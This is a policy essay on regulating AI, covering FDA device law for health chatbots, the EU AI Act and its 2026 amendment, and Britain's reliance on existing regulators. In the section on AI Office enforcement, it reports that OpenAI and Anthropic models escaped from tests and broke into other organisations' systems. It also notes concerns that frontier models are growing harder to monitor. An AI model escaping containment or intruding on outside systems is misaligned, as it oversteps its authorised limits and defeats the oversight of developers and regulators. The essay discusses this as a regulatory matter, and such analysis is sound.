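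Even a narrow rule would need a quick way to handle updates. Regulators could clear each new version of a model because it is similar to an earlier one, but the record of medical devices suggests this is risky. Each version might differ only a little from the last, yet the tenth could do things that nobody had reviewed. For software, the FDA can also agree with a company in advance on what it may change without a new review. That would suit routine fixes to a model, but a developer can't always predict which new abilities further training will produce.

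Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, though they could develop as testing improves. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, but it also recommends that governments prepare extensively before requiring approval for frontier models. The FDA had decades to learn, and got its main powers only after people had died. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that an AI regulator may not be able to learn this way, because the worst accidents could be too severe to recover from.

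## General-purpose chatbots under medical device law

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. US law defines a device partly as an instrument or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its treatment or prevention. EU and British law call this the "intended purpose" and base it on the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered a system that recorded the brain's electrical signals. The maker said the system wasn't for medical use, and the court held that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

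### The same advice from two products

Suppose a man with a swollen calf becomes short of breath. He types his symptoms into an app sold for detecting blood clots, and then into a general chatbot. Both reply, in identical words, that he may have a clot in his lung and should go to hospital at once.

The app is a medical device because its maker sells it for diagnosis. In the United States, the maker would normally need clearance or another authorisation from the FDA, and would have to report serious injuries linked to the app. In the EU, it would normally have to hire a certifier. The chatbot's developer says its product isn't meant for diagnosis, and regulators have mostly left it alone.

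Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), stated in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one a company adapts or promotes for medicine is likely to be. In *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, its July 2026 guidance on software that writes up consultations, the MHRA rejected general disclaimers when the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, for instance in a sales presentation.

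American law is more lenient towards software for doctors. In 2016 Congress excluded "decision support" software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. One is that doctors can review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software. In 2022 the FDA said that software giving a specific instruction on diagnosis or treatment would be a device, as would software for emergencies, when a doctor has no time to check the reasoning. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

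### Testing general models against the FDA's criteria

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a general model within these limits. They used May and October 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3, and told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that it had no FDA authorisation, and that it must not give specific directives, especially in an emergency.

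They then made three requests in turn. The first was for advice on a patient's preventive care, and the second was for help with an emergency, such as a stroke or an opioid overdose. In the third, which began "Please help me", they posed as an intern who didn't know what to do. Weissman and colleagues ran the sequence five times in each of five medical fields, so each percentage in the table is out of 25 replies. They also repeated the test with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions.

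| Request | Instructions | Device-like replies, GPT-4 | Device-like replies, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | With or without examples | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | Criteria only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency | Criteria and 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | Criteria only | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea | Criteria and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The instructions worked for routine questions, although Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in four of its preventive care replies before replacing it with an apology. The instructions often failed in emergencies, even without the intern's plea. The 25 replies cover only five situations, so Llama-3's rise from 36% to 76% may mean little. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but in their own examples, Llama-3 recommended aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose. Aspirin isn't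 standard treatment for either.

Device-like advice isn't necessarily harmful. If someone stops breathing after an overdose, a bystander should call an ambulance, start resuscitation and give naloxone, and a chatbot that gave this advice would meet the FDA's criteria for a device. Developers have since replaced both models, and the FDA has replaced the guidance, so these percentages don't describe today's chatbots. The study's legal point still applies, because the FDA normally authorises a device for a stated use, and a general model will answer questions outside that use unless its maker finds a more reliable barrier than a prompt.

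People also adapt general chatbots for medicine themselves. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, a 2025 study, found over 1,000 customised versions of ChatGPT for health in OpenAI's public store. More than half used a health professional's title in their name or description. Users had held over 360,000 conversations with them. Many of these would probably be medical devices under the MHRA's test.

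### Health services from AI companies

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support software and on "general wellness" products, such as fitness trackers. The FDA's commissioner said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentions AI and that the FDA didn't ask for public comment first. According to Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), the agency will not enforce device rules against certain prediction software and will exempt some wearables. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, found the revisions more measured than some had expected. A company still can't sell patients a diagnostic chatbot as a wellness product.

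The next day, OpenAI announced a service that lets people connect their medical records and health apps to ChatGPT. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company said the service could explain recent test results and help people prepare for appointments, but was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Amazon's One Medical, which runs doctors' clinics, launched an AI health assistant soon afterwards, according to Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026).

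OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT Health in the EU or Britain. It confirmed that a launch there would have to wait for further compliance work, as Pye (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*.

ChatGPT Health was at first a separate space within the chatbot. But more than 70% of early users kept having health conversations in the main chat, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. When OpenAI opened the service to all American users later in 2026, it let ChatGPT draw on their health data in any conversation, with their permission. This is more convenient for users, but it makes the health product harder for a regulator to distinguish from the general chatbot.

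The MHRA faced a similar boundary problem at a workshop in February 2026. Its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, records participants' views, not MHRA policy. They discussed Numan, a company that positioned its AI health coach as a wellness tool and planned to have it explain customers' blood tests. Participants thought the coach might become a device once it interpreted a person's own medical data. ChatGPT Health already interprets such data.

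They also thought that "You have this disease" would point to a medical device, while "You may have this disease" would not. If regulators adopted that test, a developer could avoid classification as a medical device by adding the word "may", and the man with the blood clot would act on either answer in much the same way.

### Whether chatbots should need approval

In 2023 Stephen Gilbert, a researcher in medical device regulation, and several colleagues argued that chatbots used in patient care need approval as medical devices. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, applies a similar argument to ChatGPT Health. Martin and Peile explain that when the FDA decides what a product is for, it can consider the product's design, how the company distributes it and what the company knows about its actual use, as well as its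 advertising. They argue that if OpenAI doesn't stop people from using the service to diagnose themselves, diagnosis is one of its intended uses, regardless of the disclaimer.

This is plausible for a service called "Health" that reads a user's medical records. It is less convincing for an ordinary chatbot, because a company can know about a use without intending it. Under FDA rules, the maker of an authorised device doesn't take on a new intended use merely by knowing that doctors use the device that way. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots remained outside the agency's purview.

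One reply to Gilbert, Martin and Peile is that a chatbot, like the frontier model it runs on, has no fixed use to test. Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA could authorise "generalized" decision support, though they say the best way to assess it is unknown. The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach, inspired by doctors' exams and supervision. That seems more realistic than testing every possible question, though models change more abruptly than doctors do.

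The second difficulty is that developers update their models often, and could replace a model before a slow review of it ends. But updates are also a reason for oversight, because a new version may be worse at recognising an emergency. A regulator could require developers to repeat a standard set of tests on each version.

The most important reply for patients concerns people without a doctor. Ashley Alexander, who runs OpenAI's health products, told reporters that many people lack good or timely care, and that the average American appointment lasts less than 15 minutes. Without the chatbot, some of these people would use a search engine or do nothing. Peltzman raised the same concern in his work on drug approval, about patients who go without treatment while a regulator deliberates.

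The benefit depends on how good the advice is. Alexander said that in OpenAI's own tests, its latest models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time. By then, over 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. If one in a thousand of them had an emergency, a 1% failure rate would mean 3,000 missed emergencies a week, though some of those people wouldn't have sought help anyway. A man in Florida is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a life-threatening clot in the lung. One lawsuit doesn't show how often this happens, and nobody has a good count of the people who got to hospital in time because of a chatbot's advice.

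Strict rules for regulated tools could also drive patients towards unregulated ones. Participants in the MHRA workshop worried that if an authorised tool refused questions outside its tested use, people would turn to a general chatbot that answered them. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, but this would remove the benefits of that advice along with its risks. As a middle ground, Gilbert and Freyer (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, propose that regulators adapt some rules to the strengths of these models and enforce existing rules against clearly unsafe tools. Gilbert declares share options in Ada Health, which makes symptom-checking software that competes with general chatbots.

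### The FDA's search for a policy

On 6 November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or speech. MedTech Dive reports that experts there were also worried about ordinary chatbots. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University said that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, and cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health.

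By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that contain AI, but none that used generative AI. It had admitted some generative products to a pilot scheme in which companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026. The agency would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. The most important question for chatbots is which functions count as devices, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency didn't answer it.

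The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful products to patients sooner, but drug companies have been slow to finish the studies they promised the FDA, which is a reason for caution.

Covington thinks a formal policy could be months or years away. On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says the paper isn't guidance and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

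*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of generative AI medical devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The business lobby's submission, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access and asks the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that it wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

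### The model beneath the device

A company might build a tool for calculating drug doses on a frontier model and sell it to hospitals. The FDA can keep the tool off the market, but it would review only the finished product, not the underlying model, which another company may have trained and may later change. The FDA has asked how toolmakers could detect and respond to such changes, for example through technical controls or contracts with the model's developer.

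Toolmakers may know little about the model, and the MHRA warned in 2023 that they might not have the documentation that device standards call for. The FDA has proposed a voluntary "master file", in which a developer would give the agency confidential information about its model. Toolmakers could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared this to a supplier of gel capsules telling the FDA what is in them without telling the drug company. The scheme could work well for developers that want medical customers, but those with little interest in medicine could decline to take part.

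Even if the FDA decided that ChatGPT was a medical device, it would focus on health. It would check whether the chatbot recognised a blood clot, but would have no reason to test whether the same model could write code for cyberattacks. It might discover a fault that also affected other users, such as the tendency to misread dates that disrupted both the hospital's discharge instructions and the bank's loan decisions. The FDA could make the toolmaker fix the hospital's product, but if the FDA learned of the fault from a confidential master file, the bank's regulator might never hear about it.

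## The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The FDA can examine a hospital's software but has little authority over the frontier model inside it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both. One part regulates specific uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The other imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use the models.

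### Rules for uses

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's online guide, *AI Act*. (A system is the finished product, such as ChatGPT, and the model is the part of it that generates replies.) Most systems, such as spam filters, are at the lowest level, where the Act adds no new duties.

At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices. They include social scoring, reading people's emotions in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. A 2026 amendment added the ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

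The ninth ban covers apps made for this purpose. The text of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also applies it to any system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The developer of a general image generator therefore can't escape the ban by stating a different purpose, whereas chatbot developers have mostly stayed outside medical device law by doing so.

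High-risk systems are legal if they meet detailed requirements. They include software that marks exams, sorts job applications, scores borrowers or helps to control a surgical robot. The provider has to manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and let a person oversee it. For most uses outside product law, the provider checks its own compliance. The provider can also decide that a system on the high-risk list doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because the system only sorts files before a person reads them. The provider must then write down its reasons and register the system.

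Some deployers, including public authorities and banks that score borrowers, must assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is still consulting on the form these deployers will have to fill in.

The remaining level requires only disclosure. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and deployers must label deepfakes. A shop whose cameras read customers' emotions must put up a sign, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

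### Duties for developers of models

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The developer must document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties.

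The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer has two weeks to tell the Commission that its model has met or will meet this threshold, and can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite meeting it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. This partly answers the objection that a model trained with less computation can be just as capable, but the Commission has to identify such models first.

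The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack

According to a Commission statement quoted in Fortune (2026), the systemic risks include cyberattacks, models that escape human control, harmful manipulation, violations of basic rights, and chemical, biological or nuclear disasters. The Act differs most from the GDPR in covering these risks, since the AI Office can ask a developer directly what it did to stop its model from writing attack code.

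The Commission has also suggested when a customer that adapts a model should take on the developer's duties. Under this guidance, a hospital that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original, which almost no hospital would. The threshold spares small companies duties they couldn't meet, but it misses cases where a little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour a lot.

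#### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act describes these duties in a few sentences. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to roughly the following steps:

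1. It writes a framework that describes how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept.
2. It tests each model for the listed dangers and compares the results with its own limits. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators too, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.
3. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, with its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.
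4. It watches how the model behaves in use and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

The developer doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release the model. This is closer to REACH registration than to drug approval, because the regulator receives the company's evidence but the company decides whether to go ahead. It is looser than REACH in one respect, since the developer also decides what level of risk is acceptable.

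Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### The conflict with product law

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers, for example, a forklift truck that uses AI to detect people and brake. Under the original Act, the braking system would also have had to meet the requirements for high-risk AI. The two laws overlap because both deal with assessing risks, documenting the product and instructing users. The Act let manufacturers combine much of the paperwork, but they would still have had to meet two sets of requirements. Glauner warned of this kind of duplication in 2021.

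Manufacturers also lacked technical standards explaining how to comply. According to the amendment's preamble, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and certification made the burden heavier than the EU had expected. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025. Mondaq reports that a deal due in late April 2026 slipped because the negotiators disagreed about the list of product laws. They reached a deal in May, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date the amendment took effect. That was six days before the main high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

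The negotiators settled the conflict differently for machinery than for other products. EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission will add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The Act already treated cars, trains and aircraft in much the same way.

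For medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft, the Act still applies, but the Commission can exempt them from a particular requirement where product law gives people equivalent protection. It must specify the products and requirements concerned and must not lower the level of protection. A similar preference for relying on other statutes weakened the American chemicals law. The European test is stricter because the product law must already contain an equivalent rule. Whether this test works will depend on how broadly the Commission interprets "equivalent".

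The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk, and gives more weight to the provider's stated purpose. Software has a safety function if it is intended to prevent injuries, but not if it is intended only for convenience or efficiency. This should keep trivial features out of the high-risk category, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to describe a borderline feature as a convenience, much as the maker of a medical app may prefer to call it a wellness product.

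Companies also have more time. The table shows when the main parts of the Act apply, including the two dates the amendment postponed.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The AI Office's powers over those developers, and most transparency rules |
| December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images; machine-readable marks on the output of older systems |
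| August 2027 | Duties for developers of models already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, postponed from August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

### Too little protection, or too few cuts

The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the change for machinery. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, two of its officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but the truck has kept no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The Act would have required logs and testing. The Commission has until August 2028 to write replacement rules, and nobody yet knows how much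 of the Act they will preserve.

Manufacturers can use the Act's technical standards in the meantime. Ståhl and Romani reply that a standard only explains how to meet a legal duty and can't create one. They also say the Act already had ways to prevent duplication and that lawmakers gave in to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

They are right that workers have exchanged a written law for a promise. But the change hasn't removed any existing protection, because the Act's rules for AI in products weren't due until August 2027. Those rules now won't start until August 2028 even for lifts and medical devices, so machinery needn't fall far behind if the Commission is on time. The Machinery Regulation also has some relevant rules, such as outside assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning. The main danger is that the Commission will be late, as the standards were,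 or will copy only part of the Act's requirements.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calling the changes "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and the EU has only postponed the problem.

This is largely accurate, except for machinery. Smaller companies get simpler requirements for managing quality, and all companies have a weaker duty to train their staff in AI, but a bank that scores borrowers will face much the same rules in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. Parliament said that the amendment kept the Act's main provisions. It is harder to judge whether those provisions are excessive, because no company has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, so neither side can point to actual costs or to harms prevented. If the standards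 are ready before the new deadlines, the delay will have been useful even if the rules are not cut further.

Neither complaint concerns the duties for developers of models, which the amendment left largely alone.

### The AI Office begins to enforce

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. A company therefore can't change its regulator by moving its European headquarters, as OpenAI did under the GDPR when it set up in Ireland. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk and take a model off the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that the Commission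 can fine a company just for refusing to answer.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler, who represents providers of general-purpose AI models, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and thinks the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

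The Commission has pressed OpenAI and Anthropic hardest, after both disclosed in July that their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The two companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports. Uuk summarises the questions:

- How many incidents were there, and where did they affect the EU?
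- How have the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since?
- Are new frontier models becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest?

Most reports date the requests to October. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November describes a request for additional information, so the Commission may have sent a second round.

No fine or order has followed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

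#### The exemption for research

The Commission may find that the Act doesn't cover the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the models escaped during tests. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption could cover the incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of the Act's limits. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

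If the lawyers are right, the Act has a coverage gap while developers are still testing a model, which is when they know least about it. The exemption makes sense for a university group that will never release anything, but less so for a model that can attack other people's computers from inside the laboratory. Companies that signed the Code have also promised to assess risks during development, but that promise may not extend the Act's scope.

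People also disagree about how well the Commission was informed. Brando Benifei, one of the members of Parliament who steered the Act through, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. According to a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public, though the officials were still waiting for more detail.

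#### Slow progress in the member states

National authorities will enforce most of the Act's rules on uses of AI, but many governments have been slow to set up these authorities. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a single contact point for supervision. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one, according to a parliamentary briefing that 高 cites.

The Commission had an easier task, since it only had to equip one office, while each government had to choose among its existing regulators and often pass a law. The EU gave the governments' delay as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Job applicants rejected by faulty software will not have the Act's protection until December 2027, although other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, already apply.

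The amendment moves some of the supervision to the AI Office in Brussels. The office now supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, that a developer builds on its own model, and systems embedded in very large online platforms. If a bank builds a loan tool on another company's model, national authorities supervise the tool while the AI Office supervises the model. National authorities also still supervise some systems when one company makes both the system and the model, including those used in policing, border control, the courts and finance.

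This arrangement could help close the aggregation gap, because one office will receive reports of a model's faults from many sources. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on a model. But it will still depend on national authorities to report what they find in banks and hospitals. The Act, like California's law, also doesn't provide for adding up small incidents.

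### Checking what developers declare

The Act's strictest duties depend on developers' reports about themselves. A developer calculates how much computing power it has used, which determines whether its model passes the threshold. It then chooses most of the tests, runs many of them and judges the results against limits it has set.

In November, The Future Society and two other campaign groups criticised this reliance on self-declaration in an open letter. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

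Many of the REACH dossiers that the European Chemicals Agency checked had important gaps, even though chemical tests follow standard methods. AI developers have fewer agreed methods to follow and more freedom to choose tests that make their systems look good.

The Commission has the legal power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or, where necessary, to its source code. It may do this when a developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before August, the Commission relied on developers to grant access voluntarily. In May, the American radio station KFGO carried a report that OpenAI had offered the Commission access, while talks with Anthropic hadn't reached that stage.

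Evaluation is meant for particular cases, so most models will probably reach the market without the Commission testing them. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. The amendment's preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves how many to the EU's budget process. By early December the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information and had not yet used its evaluation power on either company.

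### Influence outside Europe

Researchers disagree about whether the AI Act will shape products in other countries, as the GDPR did. Schwab and colleagues summarise the two main positions.

Christoph argued in 2026 that companies mostly won't apply the AI Act's requirements outside the EU. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild their databases and their systems for recording consent, and had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere. A developer can give European customers full risk assessments and give everyone else only what local law requires, at little extra cost.

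Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the Code of Practice would set a worldwide standard for the companies that sign it. The Code's safety measures apply to the model, not the product built on it, so a company that wanted weaker safeguards outside the EU would have to customise its models for each market.

The two positions are closer than they appear, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself if it specifies them early enough. The Act's influence outside Europe probably varies from one duty to another. A developer can easily limit paperwork to Europe or apply a filter only to European users. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to confine to one market. Protection against theft is harder still to confine, because a thief can copy the model from a server in any country and use it against Europeans.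 The Act is therefore likely to influence security and training most, and disclosure least.

A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT Health. European rules then limit what Europeans can use without changing the product Americans get.

Little evidence so far supports either side. Several leading developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so similar practices in other countries don't prove that the EU caused them. A Commission order to change a model would be a better test, because outsiders could then see whether the developer made the change everywhere.

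The EU could also have influence if other governments copied its law. Schwab and colleagues mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. They found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction except the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated, which is the Act's most distinctive requirement. But two years is a short time for a law to spread, and the sample leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier models come from.

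Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite as a sceptic, thinks governments in this position should focus on how people deploy AI. Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile, and argues that the EU's earlier digital rules spread abroad partly because few people were paying attention. Governments now treat AI as a strategic matter, and the United States is unlikely to let the EU set the rules for the largest American companies without a dispute.

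As well as relying on the market, the Commission has renewed its push for a global agreement since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk cites. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing this through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, expects talks with Congress to take time.

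## Leaving AI to existing regulators: the United Kingdom and other countries

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields. Davies and Smakman list them as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right. Labour has kept this approach since it won power in July 2024.

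The principles have no legal force of their own. If a British bank's lending tool turns down too many applicants from one ethnic group, the fairness principle gives the financial, data protection and equality regulators a reason to investigate, but they have to act under their existing laws. The government said in the white paper that it expected Parliament would eventually require regulators to take account of the principles, but no government has introduced that duty.

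Regulators get some central support. The 2023 plan included a team to monitor risks across sectors, and the government later offered regulators £10 million to build their expertise. The regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications also coordinate their work on digital companies through a joint forum.

Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap* collects opinions on how well the UK's reliance on existing regulators works. Fraser Raleigh of SEC Newgate, a communications firm, says the approach hasn't held back adoption or innovation. Jane Smith of the software company ThoughtSpot says companies have little incentive to follow principles without legal sanctions. Most of the critics sell technology or advice, and none offers measurements. Wayne Cleghorn, a technology lawyer, points out that AI from the United States, the EU and China already reflects the laws there, so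 Britain may end up with other countries' rules without choosing them.

Some parts of the economy have no regulator to apply the principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) concluded, based on a legal analysis the institute had commissioned, that this was true of much of retail and of many central government decisions, such as those on welfare benefits. It also found that no regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment. A supermarket that uses a model to sort job applications must obey equality and data protection law, but no employment regulator routinely inspects how it hires.

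### An institute that tests models but can't stop them

The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to a ministerial statement by Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. It has no statutory mandate, and developers choose which models to submit.

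The institute therefore has to negotiate for access. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in October 2026 that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. The institute was then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models. It has found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. It can warn the government and the developer about such results, but it can't delay a release.

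The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined these arrangements in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It praised the institute's work but stressed that the institute isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that developers will provide a model before release, disclose an incident or act when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than they do. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a release. Its recommendations included targeted laws and a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

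### A promised law that hasn't arrived

In 2024 the new Labour government said it would put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later it hasn't introduced a bill. In September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) quotes Narayan promising to "legislate wherever necessary".

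By December the government had decided to wait for other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree common safeguards before it introduces a dedicated law. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on frontier AI and said that independent testing before release shouldn't be a legal duty. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports his argument that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it acted alone. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

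Relying on existing regulators doesn't guarantee a country access to AI products. OpenAI kept ChatGPT Health out of Britain while it worked on compliance, even though Britain had no AI law at the time. The EU regulates frontier developers directly, and the leading American ones still sell their main models there.

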